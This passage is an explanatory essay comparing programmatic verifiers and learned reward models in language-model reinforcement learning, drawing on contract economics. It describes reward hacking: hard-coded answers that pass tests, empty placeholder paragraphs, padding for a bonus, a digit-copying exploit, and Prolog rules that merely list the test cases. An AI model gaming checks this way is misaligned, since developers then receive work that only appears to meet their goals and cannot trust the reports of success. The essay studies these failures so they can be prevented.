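# Exactness versus coverage in programmatic verifiers and learned reward models

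## What verifiers and reward models check

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring system gives it a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once the model can predict text and follow instructions. The reward usually comes from either a programmatic verifier or a learned reward model. A programmatic verifier is a hand-written program that returns pass or fail, such as a suite of software tests, a checker that compares an answer with an answer key, or a proof checker. A learned reward model is a neural network that developers train on human or AI judgments to score any response.

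Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward model fitted to people's preferences. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method developed around problems that are hard to specify, since people can say which of two replies they prefer even if they can't write down the rule. When someone can write down a rule, a program can apply it, and the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Verma's handbook for practitioners, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), describes preference training as teaching taste with a learned judge and RLVR as teaching judgment with a program.

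The true reward is what the designer wants, such as code that works, reads well and does no damage. Training instead uses a proxy reward, which is the score from a verifier or reward model. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true reward.

### The training loop

In each round of training, the software picks a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and the model being trained (the policy) writes several responses to it. The verifier or reward model gives each response a numerical score. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. The software repeats this process with new prompts, often thousands of times.

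"Better-scored" needs a point of comparison. The Chinese company DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt. If $G$ responses earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, then response $i$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. A positive advantage pushes the response's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on its reasoning models, the group size was 16, with 32 questions in each training step. Suppose 4 of 16 responses pass and earn 1 while the rest earn 0. Each passing response then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all 16 pass, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the policy nothing.

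The full GRPO objective adds two restraints on policy updates. The first limits how much changing a response's probability can raise the objective. The second penalizes the policy's KL divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ) from a reference copy of itself, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$. DeepSeek set $\beta$ low, at 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps.

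GRPO gets all its information about response quality from $r_i$. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes. If one of the four passing responses above is wrong, it gets the same +1.7 as the other three.

### How a program returns a verdict

An answer checker extracts the final answer from the response, puts it in a standard form, and tests whether it equals the reference answer by comparing strings, allowing a numeric tolerance, or checking algebraic equivalence. DeepSeek asked its model to put the final answer in a marked place, such as a box, and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of its open models, describes an even simpler method for grade-school word problems, which takes the last number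 in the response and compares it with the label.

Even a simple comparison with an answer key can go wrong. Gupta and Joshi give the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal as numbers but different as strings. If a checker rejects one because the key holds the other, that is a false negative, meaning a correct response gets no reward. A false positive is a reward for a wrong response.

Two further measures, precision and recall, summarize a checker's verdicts over many responses. In an invented batch of 100 responses, 40 are right, and the checker accepts 30 of those and 2 of the 60 wrong ones. Its precision, the share of accepted responses that are right, is 30 out of 32, or 94%. Its recall, the share of right responses that it accepts, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Precision depends on the questions as well as on the checker. If only 4 of 100 responses to a much harder question were right,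 the same checker with the same error rates would accept 3 right responses and about 3 wrong ones, and its precision would fall to about 50%.

A test suite runs the program in the response on a set of inputs and compares each output with an expected value. Typically, the program earns the reward only if it passes every test. DeepSeek trained on 17,000 competition problems with hidden test cases and 8,000 bug-fixing problems from GitHub issues, where the repaired code had to pass the project's unit tests.

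When DeepSeek prepared example solutions for its model to imitate, it collected 7,655 competition problems whose official tests were not public, so it had to create its own. A language model wrote programs that generated candidate test cases. DeepSeek then used known-correct submissions to remove invalid cases, and kept the cases that exposed flaws in known-incorrect submissions. The resulting tests separate correct programs from the incorrect ones people had already submitted, but they might miss a mistake that nobody had yet made.

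Some tasks had no usable check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

### Fitting a reward model

Raters find it hard to say that a reply deserves 7.3 out of 10 and much easier to say which of two replies is better. Developers therefore collect triples: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. They take a language model and attach an output that produces a single number $r(x, y)$, which they usually read off at the end of the response, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. To turn scores into predictions about choices they use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the notation of *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), slightly adapted, the probability that a rater prefers $y^+$ is

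$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores predict a coin toss. A gap of 1 predicts that the higher-scored response wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Fitting means adjusting the network to minimize the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

over the collected pairs. A pair in the right order with a gap of 1 costs about 0.3. The same gap in the wrong order costs about 1.3, so training pulls the scores toward the order that the raters chose.

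A reward model's predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves them unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a raw score is not an absolute measure of worth, and that developers should judge a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and by how the models trained on it behave.

The labels also have faults. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and an annotator may reward confidence when the answer is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out. The network fits these faults along with everything else in the labels. It also has to combine accuracy, tone, length and tact into one number, although the data don't record which of them decided a given comparison.

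DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness shows how much depends on the way preference data is collected. DeepSeek used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than people to judge each pair of responses. It had the model judge each pair four times, shuffled the order of the responses to cancel any bias toward the first, and kept only pairs with a clear average difference. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the 66,000 pairs so that the reward model would not learn to favor long answers. Presumably this also removed much of the information the labels might have carried about how long an answer should be.

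A model-based grader, which falls between a program and a preference model, is a language model that judges a response against a reference answer or a stated criterion. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules for questions that rules can settle and a learned model to check whether free-form answers match a reference. The same model evaluates creative writing without a reference.

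### Exactness and coverage

Exactness and coverage help to compare the signals from verifiers and reward models. Exactness is how accurately a signal reflects the condition it tests. Coverage is how much of the designer's goal the signal responds to.

A test suite checks whether a program returns specified outputs on specified inputs, and it is almost never wrong about that. Passing is only evidence that the function is correct, and the strength of that evidence depends on the inputs tested. A program can pass every test and still not do what the designer wanted, so even a fully exact signal can produce false positives when judged against the true reward. Gupta and Joshi make a related point about mathematics: whether a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive depends on whether the designer wanted a right answer or valid reasoning.

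Coverage can fail in three ways. Unchecked inputs are cases that no test includes, such as an empty list, a negative number, or a file with a space in its name. Unchecked qualities are merits that the signal doesn't score. For example, a test suite doesn't measure whether code is readable, and an answer checker doesn't measure whether the explanation would help a student. Unchecked means are ways of passing that nobody inspects, such as overwriting the test file or guessing the answer and then writing a derivation to fit it.

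Tülu 3 includes a rather clear example of a quality that a verifier doesn't check. Part of its training used prompts with formal constraints, and a small function checked each type of constraint. One prompt asked for the length of a pen, in five paragraphs separated by dividers. The model's reply consisted of the words "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on, and gave no length. A function that looks for paragraphs and dividers can't detect that the paragraphs are empty. The report includes this reply among its ordinary samples, from a run with a fairly strong penalty on drift. It says that with a weaker penalty, the model stopped producing meaningful content on such prompts.

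Reward models have coverage gaps too, though these are harder to see because the score always responds to something. A reward model covers only what its raters could perceive. If raters compare two programs by reading them, faults that appear only when the code runs won't consistently affect the labels, so the model can't learn to detect them from those labels. Coverage also depends on which text the model reads. DeepSeek's helpfulness model scored only the final summary of each response, not the reasoning before it, while its safety model scored the whole response.

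### One function, three tests

In an invented example that compares the two kinds of reward, the task is to write a function `median(xs)` that returns the median of a list of numbers. Three tests check that `[3, 1, 2]` gives 2, `[5]` gives 5, and `[4, 1, 3, 2]` gives 2.5. The policy generates three candidates.

Candidate A sorts a copy of the list with `sorted(xs)` and correctly returns the middle value, or the average of the two middle values. Candidate B looks up the expected outputs for the three test inputs in a table and returns 0 for any other input. Candidate C is the same as A except that it calls `xs.sort()`, which sorts the caller's list in place. It always returns the right median, but changing the list's order, though harmless in some programs, loses information in a program where the order recorded, say, the sequence of measurements.

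| Candidate | Reward from the tests | Reward model's score (invented) | Does it serve the designer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 1 | 2.1 | Yes |
| B: hard-coded to the tests | 1 | −1.5 | No |
| C: correct value, reorders the input | 1 | 2.3 | No |

A, B and C all pass the tests, so in a group with a fourth program that fails, GRPO gives all three the same advantage, about +0.6. B, a lookup table, exploits the inputs that the tests don't check, and C has a fault in a quality that they don't check. Writing B requires knowing the test inputs. If the tests don't appear in the prompt or in any file the policy can read, only a very lucky guess would produce a lookup table that passes.

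The reward model does well on B. A rater would see the table of three lists and mark B down at once, and the scores above predict that A beats B 97% of the time. The model does slightly worse than chance on C. In this example, raters skimming the code slightly favor the in-place version because it is a little shorter and reads just as cleanly. The scores predict a 55% preference for C over A, which is a very small error.

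GRPO can amplify that error. Suppose the policy has stopped writing programs like B, and a group contains equal numbers of A and C. The formula divides by the standard deviation, so every C gets an advantage of +1 and every A gets −1, whether the gap between their rewards is 0.2 or 0.002. In a real group, differences in naming and comments would also affect the scores, so the split would be less clean. Still, a small, consistent error can become the main thing left for the policy to learn once the large differences have gone. The tests give A and C exactly equal rewards, so they favor neither, and which version the policy writes depends on its earlier habits and chance.

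Developers can repair the verifier by adding one test that compares the list before and after the call, which is certain to remove C's reward. To repair the reward model, they would have to collect comparisons from raters who notice the difference and retrain the model, which might still learn only about the word `sort` and not about changed inputs in general.

### Why Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1 used rules

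Reinforcement learning has long used programmatic rewards, but until late 2024 the learned reward model was the standard choice for chat models. Tülu 3 introduced the name RLVR in November 2024. Its recipe kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward if the response is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. It updated the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which predates GRPO. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half on mathematics and half on formal constraints.

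The Tülu team also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's. *Tulu 3* advises against this because the verifiable reward alone did better and the combination seemed to add noise. At the 8-billion-parameter size, the verifier stage raised the grade-school mathematics score from 84.3 to 87.6 and the constraint-following score from 81.1 to 82.4. The average over six safety benchmarks, which none of the verifiers scored, fell from 87.2 to 85.5. One would expect this pattern if training on verifiable rewards weakened behavior the verifiers don't check, but one run is weak evidence for that cause.

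In its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek preferred rules wherever they applied, calling them "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* said that the company had not used neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had seen policies hack them during large-scale training and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. This applied both to models that score final answers and to process reward models, which score individual steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a policy can learn to write incorrect steps that a process reward model scores as correct.

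DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned from rule-based rewards alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for strong high-school students. But its text was hard to read and it mixed English with Chinese in its reasoning, and the rules did not measure either problem. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, even though this slightly reduced performance.

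DeepSeek still used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which it had no rules to check, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second reinforcement learning stage, because longer exposure risked reward hacking. An appendix plots one such case, in which the helpfulness reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. DeepSeek attributes this to biases or inaccuracies in the reward model. Limited coverage may also contribute, since the preference pairs used to train that model contained no reasoning questions, such as contest programming problems.

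### The claim and what would count against it

This history has led to a common view that verifiers check one narrow property perfectly and leave everything else unchecked, while reward models cover every quality but leave each slightly exploitable. Some writers see less risk in verifiers. Gupta and Joshi cite a review by Srivastava and Aggarwal that presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

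The claim about verifiers would be weakened if they often misjudged their own narrow condition, or if the qualities they ignore mostly held steady during training. An ignored quality matters less if the policy has no reason to neglect it, which depends on whether neglecting it makes the verifier easier to pass. Some formal results address that question. The claim about reward models would fail if their errors were large and concentrated in a few places, or if they missed some qualities entirely, as the median example suggests they can. Gupta and Joshi offer a rival account that bears on both claims. In the studies they survey, the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it at will.

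## What optimization does to unchecked and misweighted qualities

A policy can gain reward by neglecting an unchecked quality if the neglect frees something that the reward does depend on. Economists studied this problem in employment contracts decades before it arose for language models. In their terms, a principal (such as an employer) wants several things from an agent (such as a worker) but can measure only some of them. Here the developer is the principal and the policy is the agent.

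### Teachers and contractors

The classic treatment is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which uses as one example the dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Single-task models can't represent this dispute because they include only the effect of pay on how hard someone works, and not its effect on how they divide their effort among tasks.

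Suppose a test measures basic skills and nothing measures higher-order thinking, but teachers put some effort into both even without a bonus. If we leave out the teacher's dislike of risk, which matters for people more than for policies, the best bonus per unit of basic skills is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. $C_{22}$ is how much harder extra effort on higher-order thinking becomes as the teacher does more of it, and $C_{12}$ is how much harder it becomes as the teacher puts more effort into basic skills. Suppose $B_1 = B_2 = C_{22} = 1$. If the two tasks compete for the teacher's time, with $C_{12} = 0.5$, the bonus should be 0.5, half of $B_1$. At $C_{12} = 1$ it should be zero. If teaching one makes it easier to teach the other, with $C_{12} = -0.5$, it should be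 1.5. So even when the measurement is perfect, the right strength for an incentive on the measured task depends on how that task interacts with the unmeasured one.

Homeowners rarely offer remodeling contractors a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and the clause would be easy to write. To explain this, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and is willing to divide it between speed and care in any way. They also assume that a job done without care is worth nothing. Any bonus for speed, however small, then leads the contractor to put all the effort into speed, which makes the job worthless, so a fixed wage is best.

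Another remedy is for employers to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for output doesn't draw anyone away from quality. Developers can't easily do the same when one network learns from every reward. Employers can also forbid activities that they can't set a bonus or penalty for. This carries over well to methods that go unchecked. A developer who denies the policy write access to the test files doesn't need to reward it for leaving them alone.

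Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied these results to reward design in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). They argue that misspecified rewards are routine, for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. Designers can't think of every circumstance, more detail costs money, and nobody yet knows how to score some of the things people want. For example, it is fairly easy to reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. A designer may therefore have to weaken the reward for speed so that an unreliable reward for cooperation can have any effect. Sometimes it may be better not to reward an easily measured outcome at all.

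*misaligned agents* (2026), an economics paper on managers' incentives, argues against raising the reward for a badly measured quality because doing so makes gaming and misallocation worse. A developer who adds a learned score to cover what the tests miss takes the same risk.

Weakening an incentive is less simple for a policy than for a teacher, because halving every reward under GRPO leaves the advantages unchanged. The developer has to reduce the optimization pressure another way, such as by training for fewer steps or penalizing drift from the reference model more heavily. DeepSeek limited the number of steps, using preference rewards for only 400.

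People also follow norms that their contracts don't spell out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a worker whose contract pays for each box moved across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it because of law, reputation and guilt, even though the contract doesn't mention it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. A language model is presumably somewhere in between, since before reinforcement learning starts it has already learned a good deal about how people expect work to be done.

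### Optimizing a partial objective to the end

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the robot with no implied terms. A state of the world has $L$ attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ cannot fall below a minimum $b_i$. The robot receives a proxy utility that rises with only $J < L$ of the attributes and ignores the others. It moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible.

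By Theorem 1, if the robot settles at a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its floor in that state. Otherwise, the robot could slightly lower an omitted attribute $k$ that was above its floor and use the freed resources to raise an attribute $j$ that the proxy includes. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy utility, so the robot would not have settled at the original state.

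Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome may not be bad. If the floor for readability is "slightly clumsy", a program at the floor is still usable. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the outcome must be bad, which is that for every $u$, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact. Here, compact means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than $u$. Under this condition, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy leaves utility at or below any chosen level, however low, provided that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Conversely, if the sets aren't all compact, a robot can fully optimize some incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss.

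Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, because well-being is very hard to measure. In a hypothetical case, the system starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement, 6 of diversity and 7 of well-being, for a total of 17. It could move to 4, 4, 5 and 6, raising the total to 19. But the proxy is highest with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and nothing else, where the total is only 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the same pattern of an early gain and a later loss, and find an eventual loss for every pair of attributes the designer might include in the proxy.

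The loss in this example is limited, however, because the constraint uses squares. Pushing diversity below zero would use up resources again, so the system stops at zero. Unlimited harm requires an attribute that the optimizer can keep trading away, and text may not have many of these. The reply in Tülu 3 that consisted of paragraph labels, with no answer about the length of a pen, seems about as useless as a reply can be, but the harm is still bounded. An agent that can delete files or spend money can do more damage.

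Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant. With a suitable proxy, every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but someone has to protect a long list of attributes, some of them unknown. The KL penalty in GRPO is a rough substitute that restrains all changes, including improvements. The second is to keep revising the proxy to include whichever attributes currently give the most utility per unit of resource. This guarantees improvement only close to the current state, and only if the robot doesn't waste resources, so the person has to revise the proxy faster than the robot moves away from that state. DeepSeek did something similar on a small scale when it added a reward for language consistency after seeing its model mix languages.

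### Effective weights

Theorem 1 is all or nothing, since an attribute either appears in the proxy or falls to its floor. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a graded version that can also represent a learned score with errors. A policy divides an effort budget $B$ among $N$ qualities. Effort $e_i$ produces an amount $g_i(e_i)$ of quality $i$, with diminishing returns, and the designer values each unit at $w_i$. The evaluation covers only the first $K$ qualities, with reward weights $r_i$. The policy behaves as if it maximized $\sum_i \tilde{w}_i\, g_i(e_i)$, in which each quality has an effective weight $\tilde{w}_i$. For a quality that the evaluation covers, this is

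$$\tilde{w}_i = (1-\lambda)\, w_i + \lambda r_i$$

For any other quality the reward term drops out, which leaves only $(1-\lambda)\, w_i$.

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the reward drives behavior. The remainder, $1-\lambda$, measures the influence of the designer's real aims, to the extent that the policy has absorbed them. This influence corresponds to the implied terms that keep a worker away from the vase. Wang and Huang assume only that the policy's behavior fits the formula, not that the policy performs this calculation. They suggest estimating $\lambda$ by comparing the policy's behavior with and without evaluation.

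Their distortion index divides the effective weight by the true one:

$$D_i = \frac{\tilde{w}_i}{w_i}$$

The index is $1-\lambda$ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one, because $r_i$ is positive. Unmeasured qualities therefore fare worst. At the policy's optimum, a little more effort has the same weighted return on every quality. An unmeasured quality cannot receive more effort than in the ideal allocation, because every quality with a higher index would then also receive more, and the total would exceed the budget.

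Optimization can also harm a quality that the evaluation measures, if the evaluation gives it too little weight. Wang and Huang give the example of raters who struggle to distinguish correct but uncomfortable answers from wrong but pleasing ones. A reward model fitted to their choices gives user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, so optimization pushes the policy too far toward pleasing people. Optimization avoids this distortion only if the evaluation covers every quality and weights them in the same proportions as the designer does.

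According to Wang and Huang, a measured quality gets more effort than in the ideal allocation if its index $D_i$ is above 1, and less if it is below 1. But their optimality conditions imply that it gets more only if $D_i > \mu^*/\mu^{FB}$, where $\mu^*$ is the gain in the policy's objective from one more unit of budget and $\mu^{FB}$ is the same gain for the designer's objective in the ideal allocation. This ratio can be well above 1 when the reward gives other qualities too much weight, so even a quality whose own reward weight is too high can lose effort.

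Wang and Huang expect coverage to get worse as policies gain tools. Each tool adds at least one quality of its own (whether the policy used it correctly), and each pair of tools that interact adds another. If every pair interacts, 10 tools have 55 such qualities and 20 tools have 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of qualities it covers shrinks toward zero. They argue that a single score for the whole result is still only one dimension of feedback, so $K = 1$ however complex the model behind it, even if that score could catch many bad interactions without anyone listing them.

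If coverage is measured by the number of outputs, a learned reward model covers no more than an answer checker, which is hard to reconcile with their own formula. A single total can combine many qualities, each with its own weight. The total doesn't show which quality raised the score, but it still rewards the policy for maintaining every quality with a positive weight. The effective weights are therefore a better guide to coverage than the number of outputs.

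### Four qualities and one worthless feature

An invented example applies the formula to both kinds of reward. A program has four qualities (correctness, readability, speed and security), each with a true weight of 1. The amount of each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, the total effort available is 4 units, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. The ideal allocation is one unit of effort on each quality, which gives a total value of 4.

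With square-root returns, effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight. Suppose an exact test measures only correctness, with a reward weight of 4. The effective weight of correctness is $0.8 \times 4 + 0.2 = 3.4$, while each of the other qualities has an effective weight of 0.2. Correctness then receives 99% of the effort, and the total falls to 2.34.

Suppose a learned score replaces the test and covers all four qualities but gets every weight wrong, with 1.4 for readability, 1.2 for correctness, 0.8 for speed and 0.6 for security. The effective weights are then 1.32, 1.16, 0.84 and 0.68. The total value is 3.88, so weight errors of 20% to 40% on every quality reduce the value by only 3%.

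The last two rows of the table add a feature with no value, such as comments saying that the code is safe. The learned score credits it at 0.5, which gives it an effective weight of 0.4. If comments are as hard to produce as the real qualities, little effort goes into them. In the bottom row, the same effort produces ten times as many comments.

| Reward | Correctness | Readability | Speed | Security | Comments | True total |
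|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal allocation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Exact test of correctness | 3.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 2.34 |
| Learned score with four wrong weights | 1.26 | 1.64 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0 | 3.88 |
| Same score, comments credited | 1.22 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 3.81 |
| Same score, comments ten times as easy | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 3.16 | 1.78 |

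The first five number columns show effort. In the bottom row, comments take 79% of the effort, and the learned score does worse than the narrow test. It starts to do worse when comments are about 6.8 times as easy to produce as the real qualities. Readability also shows the problem with a cut-off of 1. Its index is 1.32 in both of the last two rows, but in the bottom row it gets only about a third of the ideal effort, because the true cut-off there is 2.25.

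Reward models are often described as slightly exploitable everywhere, but this description covers two very different cases. Small errors in the weights of real qualities do little harm, while a small weight on something worthless can do great harm if that thing is easy to produce. The size of the weight alone doesn't show which case applies. The narrow test avoids this problem only because the example assumes it is exact. If it also credited the easy comments at 0.5, its total would fall from 2.34 to 1.52.

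*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reaches a related conclusion with a statistical analysis of what happens as selection on a proxy becomes stricter, where the proxy is the true goal plus an error. The result depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail, meaning the higher chance of extreme values. If the goal does, strict selection continues to help. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, selection becomes useless and then harmful. Easily added comments act like a heavy tail in the error. The score is only slightly wrong about ordinary programs but very wrong about the few that contain a great many comments, so its average accuracy on ordinary programs is of little use for predicting the outcome of training.

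### A budget that can grow

Because these figures assume a fixed budget, cutting the reward for correctness in the narrow test from 4 to 1 raises the total from 2.34 to 3.02. If that reward drops to zero, the policy follows the designer's weights and reaches the ideal. This case corresponds to Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage, and taken literally it means nobody should train on a partial reward.

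But developers train policies to do things the policies can't yet do. Training seems to have expanded what DeepSeek-R1-Zero could achieve, since its large gain in competition math is hard to explain as effort shifted away from readability. In the example, if training nearly tripled the budget, to 11.7, a policy trained on the narrow test would again reach a total of 4. The composition would be poor, with 3.4 units of correctness and 0.2 of each other quality. The total doesn't show that this mix might suit a designer who can do without readable code but would not suit one who needs secure code.

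A language model's budget is also harder to identify than a teacher's working day. Wang and Huang have in mind the computation a model uses for a response, but a policy can often write a longer response, and some qualities take almost no extra computation. In the median example, sorting a copy of the list takes no more work than sorting the original, so the theory doesn't predict that the policy will reorder the caller's list.

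### Qualities that improve together

The models also rest on the assumption that qualities compete. Wang and Huang accept that effort on a measured quality can benefit an unmeasured one, and say that this weakens the distortion without removing it. The weakening can be large. If half of the effort spent on correctness in the four-quality example also counts toward each of readability, speed and security, the ideal is to spend everything on correctness, for a total of 6.24, and optimizing for the narrow test leads to exactly that allocation. The ideal and the optimized allocations also match for any other spillover above about 19%.

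A list of what a reward covers can't show how much harm its gaps will do without some knowledge of how the work gets done. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows this for employment contracts. When tasks are independent, the share of the achievable surplus that a risk-neutral principal and agent can keep is the squared cosine of the angle between two lists of weights, one for what the principal values and one for what the measure rewards. (In the four-quality example with a fixed budget, the share is the cosine itself, which is 0.97 for the learned score and 0.59 for the narrow test, before any comments.) Budde considers a principal who values only one of two tasks and a measure that rewards both equally. The share is 1/2 if the tasks are independent, but it rises to 3/4 with the same measure if doing each task makes the other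 easier.

Optimizing a program to pass tests often improves its results on untested inputs too, because a function that computes the median correctly works on any list. A lookup table of the tested lists would pass without working on others, but it has an advantage only if it is easier to write than the real function.

The link can also break when a developer adds another reward. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), the researchers trained a model on grade-school math problems with a reward for the right answer and a bonus for responses that differed from one another. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random or irrelevant text, which raised the bonus without lowering the answer reward. When the researchers multiplied the bonus by a measure of how closely the response matched the prompt, the model switched to padding that was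 superficially on topic. The answer check ignores padding, so padding raised the total reward only because of the bonus. The researchers didn't see this problem when a reward model scored the entire response, because that score also covered the text around the answer.

### An optimizer that may not arrive

All of this describes where optimization ends, but real training stops earlier. Goldilocks' Law, a formal result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), addresses this difference. For any amount of information about the true reward, however small, some proxy with that much information improves on current performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. In the same model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy causes a catastrophe unless the designer can supply an astronomical amount of information. In the content-recommendation example, the total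 likewise rises to 19 before it falls.

A policy also has to come across an exploit before training can reinforce it. At DeepSeek's 512 responses per step, a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 responses turns up about every 20 steps. One that occurs once in 10 million turns up about every 20,000 steps, more than ten times the length of R1's second reinforcement learning stage. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that this kind of rarity is probably why policies did not exploit planted grader biases in two of its settings, and that longer training might have changed the result.

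Once a policy stumbles on an exploit, the effect depends on how the reward treats honest work. A pass/fail verifier caps the reward for cheating, whereas a learned score usually has no cap, so responses with more and more comments could keep outscoring good code. With a verifier, if most of the group already passes honestly, a response that cheats gets the same small advantage as the other passing responses. But if the policy can't solve the problem and one response in 16 cheats its way to a pass, that response gets an advantage of about +3.9 and is the only one with a positive advantage. By this reasoning, verifiers are most exposed on problems just beyond what the policy can solve honestly.

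## Rule induction and policy decisions, where the true reward can be computed

A developer who trains on a proxy can't tell from the training logs how far the proxy has drifted from the true reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for verifiers that accept every right response. Two training runs can have the same prompts, model and verifier even though every accepted response is right in one run and some are wrong in the other. Because the updates depend only on the verifier's verdicts, both runs produce statistically identical logs, and telling them apart requires some outside knowledge of which responses are right.

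The gap between what a verifier accepts and what is correct can be very large. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had the right last two digits and wrong ones before them. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The exploit was easy to find because the model had already been trained on examples that copied the hint. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted responses during training and used the results to steer the updates, 95.2% of responses were correct.

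Two other groups avoided the problem by choosing tasks where a program can compute the true reward, or something close to it, for every response.

### Sorting trains

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used puzzles about trains. Each puzzle gives the color, length and other attributes of each train's cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to explain the labels with a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car", written in the logic programming language Prolog.

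The puzzles come from a generator that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) describe in *SLR*. It chooses a hidden rule, creates random trains, labels them with the rule, and stops when it has enough trains with each label. Over 20 levels of difficulty, the trains and attributes become more numerous and the rules become longer. The prompt asks for the shortest correct rule in the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body`, meaning that a train is eastbound if the conditions in the body hold.

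The checker runs the answer on the trains in the puzzle and passes it if it classifies every eastbound train, and no westbound train, as eastbound. Several rules can fit the same trains, so comparing the answer with the hidden rule would reject good answers. *SLR* calls this checker a "perfect symbolic judge", which is accurate when it is used to test labels.

In the simplest example, `train0` has a red car and goes east, while `train1` has a blue car and goes west. A model that has found a rule might write `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red)`. But the answer `eastbound(train0)` also passes, although it only states that `train0` is eastbound. Prolog treats whatever it can't derive as false, so `train1` correctly counts as not eastbound. This shortcut works like the lookup table in the median example, but it is easier to write because the prompt contains every test case and its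 answer.

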